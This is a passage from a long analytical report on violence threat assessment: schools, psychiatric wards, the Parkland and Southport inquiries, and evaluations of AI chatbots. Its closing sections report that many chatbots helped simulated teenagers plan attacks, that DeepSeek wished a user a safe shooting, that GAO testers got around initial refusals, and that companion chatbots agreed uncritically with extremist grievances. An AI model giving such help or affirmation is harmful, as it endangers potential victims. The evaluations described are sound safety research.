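
To detect an effect on planned killings, a trial would have to be far larger than the Virginia one, which followed 40 schools for one year. As a rough calculation, suppose that one school in 10,000 has a planned killing each year and that threat assessment prevents half of them. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 49 killings in the comparison schools and 25 in the schools using threat assessment, which means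 following each group for about 490,000 school-years. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so the trial would have to include all of them for almost ten years.

Maeng (2024), in *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida*, likewise doubts that a randomised trial is feasible. She finds it reassuring that no student had been the victim of a homicide at a Virginia school since 1998, or at a Florida school since 2018, but accepts that this is not rigorous evidence. Virginia's record began three years before Cornell's team started work on the guidelines. Even modest trials are hard to arrange. Researchers in Virginia planned a randomised trial of online training but could not recruit enough schools, according to a summary report, *Student Threat Assessment*.

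### Race and disability in school referrals

Critics worry that threat assessment gives schools another way to punish Black students and students with disabilities. End Zero Tolerance's *Student Safety >> Other Safety Measures*, a campaign page, collects news coverage of such concerns, including an article on whether school safety procedures infringe disability rights. It also lists the case of a Tennessee school that paid $100,000 to the family of an 11-year-old whom police had arrested under a law on school threats.

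Referral figures support part of the criticism. In Florida, 1.5 per cent of Black students had a threat assessment during the year, compared with 0.9 per cent of white students and 0.6 per cent of Hispanic students. Students with special education plans made up 15 per cent of enrolment but 33 per cent of those assessed.

Cornell, Maeng and their colleagues reply that outcomes after referral are much more equal. Schools suspended 27 per cent of the Black students they assessed, 26 per cent of white students and 25 per cent of Hispanic students. Black students were 1.6 times as likely as white students to be expelled after an assessment, but 2.4 times as likely across all school discipline in the same districts. Arrest and charge rates did not differ significantly by race. Students with special education plans were less likely than others to be expelled. In the Virginia trial, Black and white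 students benefited about equally from the training.

But equal treatment after a referral does not cancel out unequal referrals. A Black student in Florida was about 1.7 times as likely as a white student to be assessed and suspended, based on multiplying each group's referral rate by its suspension rate.

Nobody has established how much of the gap in referrals comes from bias and how much from differences in behaviour. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. If staff referred Black students on weaker grounds, those students should have attacked someone less often than other assessed students. Their odds of an attack were slightly higher, by a factor of 1.26, and the factor for students with special education plans was 1.34. But the same schools made the referrals and recorded the attacks, and a teacher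 who sees a Black student as more threatening might also be quicker to record a scuffle as an attack.

The laws surrounding threat assessment can matter as much as the method. ProPublica reports that Tennessee passed a law requiring schools to expel students who threaten mass violence, and less than two weeks later passed another requiring threat assessments. Cornell calls the two approaches "antithetical". If the school must expel the student either way, a team has little reason to work out whether a threat was a joke.

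### A daily checklist on psychiatric wards

Psychiatric wards are a better place to test whether assessment reduces violence, because assaults are frequent and staff are there to see them. Many wards use the Brøset Violence Checklist, a Norwegian instrument that predicts violence over the next 24 hours. *The Predictive Properties of Violence Risk Instruments May Increase by Adding Items* describes nurses on one ward who spend about an hour with the patients each shift before filling in the checklist. They mark six behaviours as present or absent: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects.

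Each behaviour scores one point. Under the standard guidance described in *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a total of 0 means low risk. At 1 or 2, staff should take preventive measures. At 3 or more, they should take them immediately and prepare for an attack.

*Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*, a review, describes two randomised trials. In 2008 Abderhalden and colleagues reported that violent events fell by 41 per cent on wards that used the checklist, and coercive measures by 27 per cent. The fall in coercion matters because staff could have reduced assaults by restraining more patients. In 2011 Van de Sande and colleagues reported that wards using the checklist every day, together with other risk scales, had fewer violent events than comparison wards.

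These trials are the strongest evidence that structured assessment can reduce violence, but there are only two. Nurses know when they are using a checklist, and if they also report the incidents, their expectations could affect the results. The second trial cannot show how much the checklist contributed on its own.

Filling in the checklist is not enough to prevent injuries. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, a report on an improvement project at one hospital, examined 107 injuries to staff. The patient's recorded score was 0 in 40 cases and 1 in 16, and there was no score in three, so more than half of the injuries followed a low score or none. The project team attributes this to a gap in practice and stresses accurate scoring and a proper response. Some patients may also have become violent without showing any of the six behaviours. The figures cover only injuries, so they have the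 same limits as studies of attackers.

### A trial that found no benefit

*Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry* (Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of structured assessment at three Dutch clinics. The clinics' patients lived in the community, and many had committed violent or sexual offences. The researchers randomly assigned 58 case managers and 632 of their patients to either usual care or a new way of reviewing treatment.

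In the new reviews, the case manager rated the client's strengths and vulnerabilities with a structured judgment tool called the START. The client did the same on a separate form, and the two then compared their answers and agreed on a treatment plan. The main outcome was whether the client's file recorded any violent or criminal incident in the last six months of follow-up.

That share fell from 22 to 15 per cent across the whole trial, but the new reviews did not help. At the end, 18 per cent of clients in the assessment group had a recorded incident, compared with 13 per cent in usual care. The odds ratio was 1.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 2.44), so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with at most a small benefit.

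Many clients in the assessment group did not receive the structured reviews the researchers had planned. Thirty-five per cent had none, 42 per cent had one, and only 23 per cent had more than one. The 310 clients had 297 reviews between them over an average of 16 months. But the researchers found no benefit even among clients who had more than one review, so poor delivery does not fully explain the lack of benefit.

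Troquete and colleagues suggest several other possible explanations. Clients had already been in treatment for more than two years on average, and usual care may have been good. Case managers could identify a risk, such as debt or a destructive relationship, without being able to do much about it. Agreeing on the plan with the client may also have shifted attention from the causes of offending to the client's general wellbeing. The researchers could not tell whether the assessments had changed anyone's treatment.

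### What the successful methods have in common

Nurses using the Brøset checklist assess a patient at least daily, so scores are rarely out of date. In the Dutch trial, by contrast, a typical client had one review or none in more than a year. School teams start assessing a student soon after a threat, though not daily, and Daviess advises them to reassess even transient cases when new information appears.

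The checklist and the school guidelines also tie each level of concern to a response. A nurse who records a score of 3 knows what to do next, and so does a school team that cannot rule out a threat to kill. Dutch case managers who used the START, by contrast, finished with a list of problems and had to negotiate a plan from it.

Both methods also include follow-up. On a ward, the next shift's assessment shows whether a patient has calmed down. In the school guidelines, following up is the fifth step, and leaving it out can be disastrous. Daviess describes a Denver-area student who killed a classmate in 2013. A school team had rated the student as a low-level risk despite a long record of threatening behaviour. The team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan included too little follow-up.

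The ward trials also differed from the Dutch one in the patients, the setting and how closely staff could watch people, so frequent assessment, a set response and follow-up may not explain the different results. A nurse who sees a patient becoming agitated can step in within minutes, but a case manager may not see a client again for weeks. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups of wards the same checklist and having only one group use fixed responses.

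## Inquiries into warnings that public services missed

After a massacre, governments investigate why nobody stopped the attacker, and they can obtain police files, school records and phone data that researchers rarely see. Two of the most detailed accounts concern the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and the 2024 knife attack in Southport, England. In both cases, people had warned the authorities about the attacker well beforehand.

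### Two tips to the FBI before Parkland

On 14 February 2018, a 19-year-old former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. The FBI had received two warnings about him through its Public Access Line, a contact centre in West Virginia that takes tips for all the bureau's field offices. *Statement of David Bowdich* (Bowdich, 2018), the FBI deputy director's testimony to a Senate committee, traces how the FBI handled both.

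The first warning came by email in September 2017 from a video blogger in Mississippi. Someone had commented on one of his YouTube videos that they were going to be "a professional school shooter". The username was the future attacker's real name. An agent and a local officer interviewed the blogger, searched FBI databases and public websites, and closed the lead after about two weeks because they did not think they could identify the commenter. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018) adds that the two could have asked YouTube for help, but did not expect the federal prosecutor's office to agree.

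On 5 January 2018 a friend of the attacker's family called the FBI. The Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report* (2019), from Florida's official inquiry, says that she spoke for 13 minutes. She described his guns, his worsening temper and the animals he had mutilated, and gave the address and phone number of the family he was living with. She was afraid he would attack a school. The operator searched the FBI's records and found the closed lead from September, so the bureau now had a name and address to go with the comment. The operator consulted a supervisor, and they closed the call as having no lead value.

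It is still unclear why. The operator did not ask the standard follow-up questions, according to the House Oversight Committee, and nobody made a record of her conversation with the supervisor. MPR News' *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018) reports that the two later gave different accounts of it. Bowdich acknowledged in The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting* that they had discussed that the caller had already told the local police.

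The caller was probably referring to her conversation with the Broward County Sheriff's Office five weeks earlier, when she had warned that he "might be a Columbine in the making". The deputy who took that call wrote no report and told her to try the police in the town where the young man had last lived. The FBI therefore left the matter to a sheriff's office that had already directed her to another force.

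The bureau has since doubled the number of special agents who supervise the review of tips. Software now scores summaries of the more serious calls against a list of threat words, and an agent must review any call containing one of those words before an operator can close it as having no value. This should catch some mistakes, but the January operator also asked for a second opinion, and the warning was still missed.

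### The school's own threat assessment

The school had assessed the attacker in September 2016, sixteen months before the shooting. The team had the usual members: two assistant principals, a teacher, a mental health professional and a sheriff's deputy. The commission judged the district's assessment form to be comprehensive. But the assistant principal responsible for the case had never taken part in a threat assessment in 31 years of working in schools and did not know where to find the form. A colleague had to start the paperwork and interview the student.

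The school banned the student from bringing a backpack. A mental health evaluation found that he did not meet the legal criteria for an involuntary examination, and the commission saw no evidence that this conclusion was wrong. A search of his home found no guns.

The team appears to have closed this first assessment on the day it began. A second, more detailed one followed, but nobody the commission interviewed could explain how or why it started. Staff then gave the student incorrect information about his options for special education, and he chose to give up those services and stay at the school. The assistant principal closed the second assessment, and neither the principal nor the district reviewed it.

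The result of the September search of the student's home was correct at the time, but it was out of date about nine weeks later, when he bought his first gun. In February 2017 he moved to an adult learning centre, and three days after enrolling there he bought the rifle he later used in the attack. The school district never carried out another threat assessment.

The commission wanted district officials to review every second-level assessment and suggested that Florida consider Virginia's approach. Florida then adopted Cornell's guidelines, which include a follow-up step, but having a form does not ensure that an untrained administrator will carry it out.

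### Three referrals to Prevent before Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, at a children's dance class in Southport and injured ten other people. Schools had referred him three times to Prevent, Britain's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Counter-terrorism police assess each referral first and can close it or pass it to Channel, a panel of council, police, social work, education and mental health staff that arranges voluntary support. The counter-terrorism officers never sent his case to Channel.

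The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) reconstructs the three decisions from police case notes. A teacher made the first referral in December 2019, when the boy was 13. His previous school had excluded him for having a knife, and he admitted taking one there ten times. Staff at his new school had found him researching American school shootings in a computing lesson. Within a week of the referral, police arrested him for attacking a pupil at his previous school with a hockey stick while carrying a knife.

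The officer who assessed him recorded violent capability, an intent to harm people he said had bullied him, and a possible list of targets. According to the notes, he had also called the Manchester Arena bombing a good thing. Two officers visited him at home in January 2020. He told them that a link in a news article had led him to the searches, which the reviewer did not find credible. Police closed the case on 31 January, although they were still examining his devices and the school had not supplied his search history. They did so on the grounds that there was no terrorism or extremism concern and that other services were already helping him.

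The second referral, in February 2021, concerned social media posts about the former Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi. A pupil had shown them to staff at his old school. An officer emailed the school to ask whether it had other concerns, looked for his accounts online, and found none. The officer marked grievances, capability and intent as "non evident at this stage", even though the earlier assessment had described capability and intent. Because the officer had made so few enquiries, "don't know" would have been more accurate. The new record also spelled his surname differently, which may be why the supervisor who approved the closure could not find the first case.

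In April 2021 a teacher saw that he had been reading about a London bombing and reported his intense interest in the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The officer who assessed this third referral knew about the other two, but suspected a "knee jerk" reaction by the school, which had been told it could refer him again. The officer attributed the pupil's interests to curiosity about current affairs. The new form had the date and reference number of the second referral, which suggests that the officer had reused the earlier form. Police closed the case in May because they again saw no extremism and he was waiting for a special education plan.

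Part of the problem may have been that Prevent officers misunderstood a label used by a police intelligence unit. The unit assessed each referral for "CT/DE relevance" to decide whether the information belonged in a counter-terrorism database. The reviewer suspects that the officers took a negative answer to mean that the boy himself was of no concern. The unit also recommended closing the cases, although that decision was up to the Prevent officers.

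The review found that police had largely followed the rules and met their deadlines, but it disagreed with their judgment and concluded that the first referral alone justified sending the case to Channel.

### The Southport Inquiry and changes to Prevent

A public inquiry led by Sir Adrian Fulford examined all the services that had dealt with the Southport attacker and published its first report on 13 April 2026. Fulford said the attack "could have been - and should have been - prevented" (Arrowsmith, 2026, *Southport Inquiry*). The report identifies five fundamental problems and makes 67 recommendations, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers, whose barristers acted for the local police.

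The inquiry found opportunities to intervene long after Prevent had closed its last case on the attacker. In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife, and he admitted that he wanted to stab someone. Mersey Reporter says they neither arrested him nor searched his home. Mental health services discharged him days before the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Southport Attack Report*. Fulford also criticised professionals for using the attacker's autism to excuse increasingly violent behaviour, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* describes. Counter Terrorism Policing accepted that it had contributed to the collective failure.

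Prevent has since adopted a structured form, the Prevent Assessment Framework, which was due to start in September 2024. It prompts assessors to consider how relevant each factor is to Prevent, much as HCR-20 assessors rate how relevant a factor is to a particular person's violence. The Home Office review predicted that this would only partly solve the problem. In 2021, officers already had a form with headings for grievances, capability and intent, but they still left out what their colleagues had written under those headings.

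Police also adopted a policy in January 2023 of treating repeat referrals as a possible sign of higher risk. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) announces a further mandatory step before anyone can close a repeat referral, and a taskforce on people fascinated with violence. Schools Week's *Child Prevent referrals to be routinely escalated* describes a plan to routinely send children's cases to Channel.

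Sending more cases to Channel would add considerably to its work. Prevent received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, according to Home Office statistics. The reviewer warned against widening the programme to include everyone with complex needs.

Prevent's narrow scope leaves schools without enough help for children who are fixated on violence. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) reports that at least 65 per cent of referrals of children from schools and colleges went back to education settings. The second phase of the Southport inquiry, which began hearings in September 2026, is considering what to do about people who are fixated on violence but have no clear ideology. In October, a senior education official told the inquiry that Prevent was "not working" for schools (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent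 system needed, says DfE boss*). The inquiry also heard that councils need guidance so that they do not have to decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

### Four recurring faults

Staff often judged each contact in isolation. The Broward sheriff's office had dealt with the Parkland attacker 21 times, mostly over family arguments and other minor matters, and different deputies handled the calls. Poor record-keeping made this worse in England, where one surname had a different spelling in each of three referrals. An AI company could similarly lose a user's history if it bans the user and they open another account.

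But better records would not have been enough. The FBI operator found the September tip, and the officer who assessed the third Prevent referral had read about the first two. They seem to have been reassured because the earlier cases had been closed. A closed case is reassuring only if somebody investigated it properly, and in both countries the first investigation had left an important question unanswered.

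Services also closed cases that did not fit the type of threat they handled. Prevent officers looked for an ideology and found none. A letter to Prevent staff in June 2019 had said that an obsession with massacres could qualify even without a particular target group, but some readers found the letter ambiguous. In Florida, a neighbour reported in 2016 that the future attacker had posted a picture of a gun on Instagram with a message about shooting up the school. The deputy noted "no threats" and told the officer stationed at the school. Deciding whether a case is terrorism, or whether a post is an explicit threat, may determine which agency should act, but it does not establish whether the person is dangerous.

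Exchange Chambers' *Southport Inquiry* says that no institution took overall responsibility for the risk the Southport attacker posed. Prevent closed his case partly because other services were involved, but those services were not managing the danger he posed to other people. The Public Safety Commission likewise found that no health professional knew the Parkland attacker's full history. At least 30 people knew of his troubling behaviour and either did not report it or reported it without result.

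Finally, nobody followed up properly in either case. A Prevent officer checked police databases six and twelve months after the first closure, which was more than the rules required. But the notes from those checks do not mention the results from the boy's devices or his school search history, which police had been waiting for when they closed the case. The Parkland attacker stopped treatment after he turned 18, and his main mental health provider last saw him more than a year before the shooting.

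Reopening cases can also do harm. DOJ OIG, the US Justice Department's watchdog, warned that some FBI offices may have affected people's civil liberties when they revisited closed terrorism assessments. A second look is most justified when new information arrives or an important enquiry is unfinished, and both applied at Southport.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event, to see it as more predictable than it was. Inquiries are especially prone to it because investigators start with the attack and work backwards. The Parkland commission gathered 69 incidents in which the attacker had threatened someone, been violent, talked about weapons or otherwise caused concern. The incidents spanned sixteen years, starting when he was three, and averaged about four a year. Education Week's *School Climate & Safety News in Brief* (2018) reports the commission chair's comment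 that the attacker's escalation had been obvious "in the aggregate", but no official had seen the incidents together before the shooting.

The commission also calls a fascination with guns and the military a primary indicator of future violence, but it did not count the teenagers who have that interest and never hurt anyone.

One way to limit the bias is to judge a decision by the standards in force when someone made it. The FBI's handling of the January call fell short of those standards, so criticizing it doesn't require knowing about the shooting. ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter* reproduces a statement in which the bureau said its existing protocols required staff to treat the call as a potential threat to life and send it to the Miami office.

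The verdict on Prevent is more open to challenge, because the officers mostly followed policy and the reviewer called part of the assessment "highly subjective". The reviewer worked from documents, could not obtain all of them, and did not interview the officers, who had no chance to reply. *Prevent Learning Review*, an article by the campaign group Prevent Watch, disputes the argument for treating the three referrals cumulatively. The criticism of the unfinished enquiries is harder to dismiss, because closing a case before the evidence arrives is bad practice even if the person turns out to be harmless.

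### What an inquiry cannot count

Like the studies of attackers, an inquiry leaves out similar cases in which no harm followed. The FBI's line took 765,000 calls in 2017, and Bowdich estimated that one in ten became a lead, according to WGBH's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018). By that estimate, nearly 690,000 calls did not. The commission's report does not give the number of these that described an armed young man who might attack a school. The FBI could easily investigate five such calls a year thoroughly, but with 5,000 it would need a first step that takes less work, such as calling the local police.

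Prevent has the same difficulty. In *Yvette Cooper announces major Home Office review*, Silver (2025) reports that Prevent received referrals for 162 people in one year because of their interest in school massacres. Assessors would need to know what happened to all 162 to judge how much weight such an interest deserves.

An inquiry also cannot establish with certainty that a different decision would have prevented the attack. Fulford was confident that the Southport attack was preventable, while Bowdich told senators that nobody would ever know whether an investigation would have stopped the Parkland shooting. Channel's support is voluntary, and more than three years passed between the last Prevent referral and the Southport murders. The panel might have kept track of the boy all that time, or his family might have refused its help.

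An audit of ordinary cases can show how often staff make mistakes. In 2017 the FBI told its field offices to review three years of terrorism-related assessments, and they found problems in 6 per cent, according to *FBI handling of terror-related tips is flawed, report finds*. Good Morning America reports that people the bureau had previously assessed or investigated carried out at least six attacks in the United States between 2009 and 2017. The 6 per cent figure is a better guide to everyday practice because the review included cases that did not lead to an attack. But it does not show how many of the problems made an attack more likely.

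### Reviews of averted plots

Studies of averted plots, such as the Secret Service's review of disrupted school attacks, partly correct the picture given by inquiries into failures such as Parkland, because researchers can compare the two. If the warnings in the averted cases were just as vague and scattered, good follow-up probably explains why those attacks were stopped. But if friends had reported a date and a hidden gun, the inquiries may be expecting staff to recognise danger from much weaker evidence than the people who stopped those plots had.

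These reviews have their own hindsight bias. After an arrest, a boastful message can look like a firm plan, and nobody can find out whether the plotter would have carried it out.

A fair comparison would need three groups: completed attacks, disrupted plots, and similar warnings that came to nothing. Florida's school records partly supply the third group, since they include 12,595 assessments after which the student made no known attempt to hurt anyone. Researchers could select the cases that most resembled Parkland at the time of the assessment and ask people who did not know the outcomes to judge them alongside the files of attackers.

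## Tests of AI models as assessors and as conversation partners

A company that uses an AI model for triage relies on it to recognise danger in what a person writes and to reply without making the danger worse. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. They test assessment by giving a model a finished description of a person and comparing its rating with an expert's. For conversation, they pose as a user whose messages raise concern and examine the model's replies.

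### ChatGPT and the TRAP-18

Acklin and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to rate the same case file as their two human experts, using the TRAP-18. The file was a 2,850-word anonymised account of a real person. In an early trial the model could describe the TRAP-18 but got its items wrong, so the researchers gave it a 2,430-word teaching guide based on the manual. They then told it to mark each item as present, absent or unknown and to give its evidence.

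ChatGPT agreed with both experts on all eight warning behaviours. It took less than two minutes, while one expert needed three hours and the other two and a half.

Agreement was weaker on the ten longer-term characteristics. ChatGPT reached a kappa of 0.62 with one expert and 0.23 with the other, compared with 0.58 between the two experts. The researchers suspected that a double negative had caused the disagreement on one item, failure to join an extremist group. When they reworded that item, ChatGPT agreed with the experts on it but changed its answers on two others, and its kappa with the first expert fell to 0.48.

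The perfect score on the warning behaviours also came from a single run. The researchers later repeated the procedure five times with the same file and guide, and only two runs matched the experts on all eight behaviours. One run missed the person's fixation, one wrongly added identification, and one wrongly added last resort behaviour. The runs differed even though the researchers had asked for a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make a model's answers as predictable as possible.

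All five runs found leakage and a direct threat, so the usual advice to start managing the case would have been the same each time. But for a person with only one borderline behaviour, that advice could depend on which run the assessor saw.

Eight ratings of one person are very little evidence. If the items were independent, a model with a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with the experts on each one would agree on all eight about 43 per cent of the time. Both experts co-wrote the study, as did Meloy, who earns money from the TRAP-18. ChatGPT-4o is now several generations old. Newer models may well do better, but researchers would have to test them on many cases, with raters who had no stake in the result.

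The study tested only part of an assessor's job. Someone had already gathered the records and condensed them into a few pages. Neither the experts nor ChatGPT had to propose a plan for managing the person, and the researchers did not check whether the ratings predicted anything. The results support the modest conclusion that a model can find evidence for well-defined items in a well-prepared file.

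The researchers told ChatGPT to mark a factor as absent if the evidence for it was unclear. A company that applied this rule to chat logs would wrongly record many unknown factors as absent.

Acklin and colleagues recommend that a human expert rate the case first, then run the model several times, look at the disagreements and make the final decision. An expert who saw the model's answers first might go along with them.

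### Whether models rank cases consistently

A reviewer with hundreds of flagged conversations also needs to know which to read first. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studied how consistently LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek ranked homeless people for services and ranked patients in emergency departments. The models compared two cases at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking.

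Such answers can contradict each other. A model may put Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carl, and Carl ahead of Ana, which leaves no correct order for the three. The coefficient of consistency measures how often this happens:

ζ = 1 − (circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples)

Forty cases contain 9,880 different groups of three, of which at most 2,660 can be circular. If 266 were circular, ζ would be 0.9.

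A model can also give rankings that are each perfectly coherent but quite different from one run to the next. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Forty cases make 780 pairs, so a tau of 0.8 would mean that two runs put 78 of those pairs in opposite orders.

LLaMA's judgments had the fewest contradictions within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A company that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore choose the wrong model. Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right, since a model that always put angry messages ahead of calm planning could score perfectly on both.

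### Sorting psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' judgments with a set standard on 112 invented cases, divided equally between four levels of urgency. Routine cases needed only self-care or an appointment already booked, intermediate cases an assessment within a week, urgent cases an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and emergencies an immediate assessment. For each case, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in a single message and chose a level.

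Under-triage means choosing a level that is not urgent enough, and over-triage means choosing one that is too urgent. The chatbots made far more errors of over-triage:

| Correct level | Chose correctly | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46.2% | 53.8% | not possible |
| Intermediate | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Urgent | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Emergency | 94.5% | not possible | 5.5% |

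Of the 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, and Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for 14 of those. Seven models missed none. When the researchers used the judgments of 50 clinicians as the standard instead of their own labels, the chatbots missed 8.1 per cent of emergencies.

The models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies but assigned the correct triage level in only 43 per cent of cases. Grok-4 had the highest overall accuracy, at 72 per cent, and missed one emergency.

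The models put the cases in roughly the right order but set their thresholds too low. The researchers used one set of messages to work out a correction for each model, such as treating some of its "urgent" answers as "intermediate". They then applied the corrections to new messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51 to 68 per cent, and no model missed more emergencies. A company could make similar corrections, although the researchers have not shown that they work on new cases. The company could not rely on the models to identify doubtful answers, because they reported high confidence in 96 per cent of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies.

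Some of the errors reflect real uncertainty. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63 per cent of the time, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58 per cent of the time. Few of the clinicians were known to be specialists in psychiatry.

Over-triage would do far more damage if a model decided which users to report to the police than if it only suggested seeing a doctor. The test also contained as many emergencies as routine cases, but almost all of a company's users would be routine cases, which the models over-triaged about half the time.

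Only three of the 28 groups of cases concerned violence against others. They included three emergencies, which the chatbots rated 44 times and under-triaged once. In that case, a person with hallucinations, a named target and a stated plan had already tried to force their way into a neighbour's home. Llama 4 Maverick described the risk as immediate but recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

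Success in 43 of 44 cases is encouraging, but the cases were very clear. The messages were typically more than 500 words long, gave every relevant fact and ended by asking how urgently the person needed help. Someone planning an attack would be unlikely to write such a message. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot would notice a missing fact and ask about it.

The results may not apply to finished products either, because companies add instructions and filters to the underlying models. Weilnhammer and colleagues contrast their findings with a separate test, on mostly physical complaints, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6 per cent of emergencies. By August 2026 the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4, so they could not repeat six missing trials.

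### Requests for help with an attack

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how ten chatbots respond to people who appear to be planning violence. They published the results, based on 720 responses, in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues.

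Before the user asked for practical information, the researchers hinted at the user's motives with details such as racist remarks or incel terminology, the slang of an online subculture of men resentful of women. These hints gave some reason to suspect the requests that followed. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped.

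A model can refuse a request without discouraging the user from violence. Snapchat's My AI usually refused, but only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses. Claude also often suggested a crisis line. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which reproduces the campaign group's summary, describes a reply in which DeepSeek cheerfully wished the user a safe shooting.

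The test provides good evidence that these products often missed fairly strong hints. The percentages are less informative because they depend on the scenarios and on what the researchers counted as help. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Companies have released newer models since the test.

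Later tests suggest that the problem persists. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots, despite initial refusals. Kitson's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026) describes a British non-profit's tests of more than 130 AI systems, 60 per cent of which failed. That figure counts every system equally, however many people use it, so it does not show how often an ordinary user would get a dangerous answer.

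### Longer conversations about grievances

Many worrying conversations contain no request for practical help. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, examined how ten chatbots responded to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts held separate conversations with each chatbot on each subject. They played a curious person with a grievance, then a committed believer, and finally a believer who wanted to act. Each conversation had ten prompts, which produced 1,800 responses.

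The analysts used the same two opening messages and then improvised. They sorted each reply by type, such as a rebuttal, a refusal to continue or uncritical agreement, and scored its risk from 1 to 5. A reply that clearly discouraged harm scored 1, one that reinforced a harmful belief scored 4, and one that endorsed or assisted harm scored 5. Each analyst also scored the other's conversations, and they discussed their disagreements.

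Arya, the chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, produced 162 high-risk responses out of 180. Among the nine mainstream chatbots, about one in 30 responses was high risk, and a little over half challenged or redirected the user. Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, were more likely to agree uncritically. Nomi did so in 49 per cent of responses and Replika in 42 per cent, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Gemini fell between the two groups, at 24 per cent.

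The companions may have performed poorly partly because the researchers gave their characters traits such as loyal, edgy and free of judgement, which probably encouraged agreement. Users can choose similar settings, so the risk is real, but the comparison with general-purpose chatbots is not quite fair.

The average risk score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation continues. But the analysts could press harder wherever they noticed a weakness, which would also raise the later scores. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending every chatbot the same ten messages in different orders.

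The chatbots were also not much more careful with a user who wanted to act than with one who was just curious. A school team or ward nurse using a structured method would respond more strongly as the signs of danger increased. Claude was the only model in the study that consistently calmed conversations while recognising where they might lead.

ChatGPT and DeepSeek did much better in this study than in the campaign group's test. ChatGPT never actively encouraged an extremist view, and 72 per cent of its responses challenged the user in detail and offered guidance or resources. The two tests may have used different versions of the chatbots, and they also set different tasks. A chatbot can argue well against a hateful belief and still answer a practical question from someone who holds it, so a company would need to test both behaviours.

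The study tested ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, among others. The companies behind all four have since released newer models, so the rankings may have changed.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, published a benchmark of 11 chatbots called Elevate in November 2026. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that a simulated user talks to each chatbot over several turns. Researchers, and people who help extremists leave their movements, check that the scenarios are realistic. The project compares human judges with AI ones but treats the experts' scores as the standard.

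Elevate distinguishes between users who want information and users who want to talk about a grievance, as Mackenzie Rice of the foundation explains in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. A chatbot has to recognise when to refuse a request for information or leave something out of its answer, and it has to avoid feeding the anger of a user with a grievance. The distinction is useful because refusing to talk to an angry person may achieve nothing.

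The judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as harmful, particularly when a user might only be venting. A chatbot fails a conversation if a majority of judges fail it. This is a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but the result doesn't show how close the vote was. A reply that two of five judges thought dangerous would get the same pass as one that worried none of them. Publishing the votes as well would help companies find the cases experts are unsure about.

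### Replies that address mixed feelings

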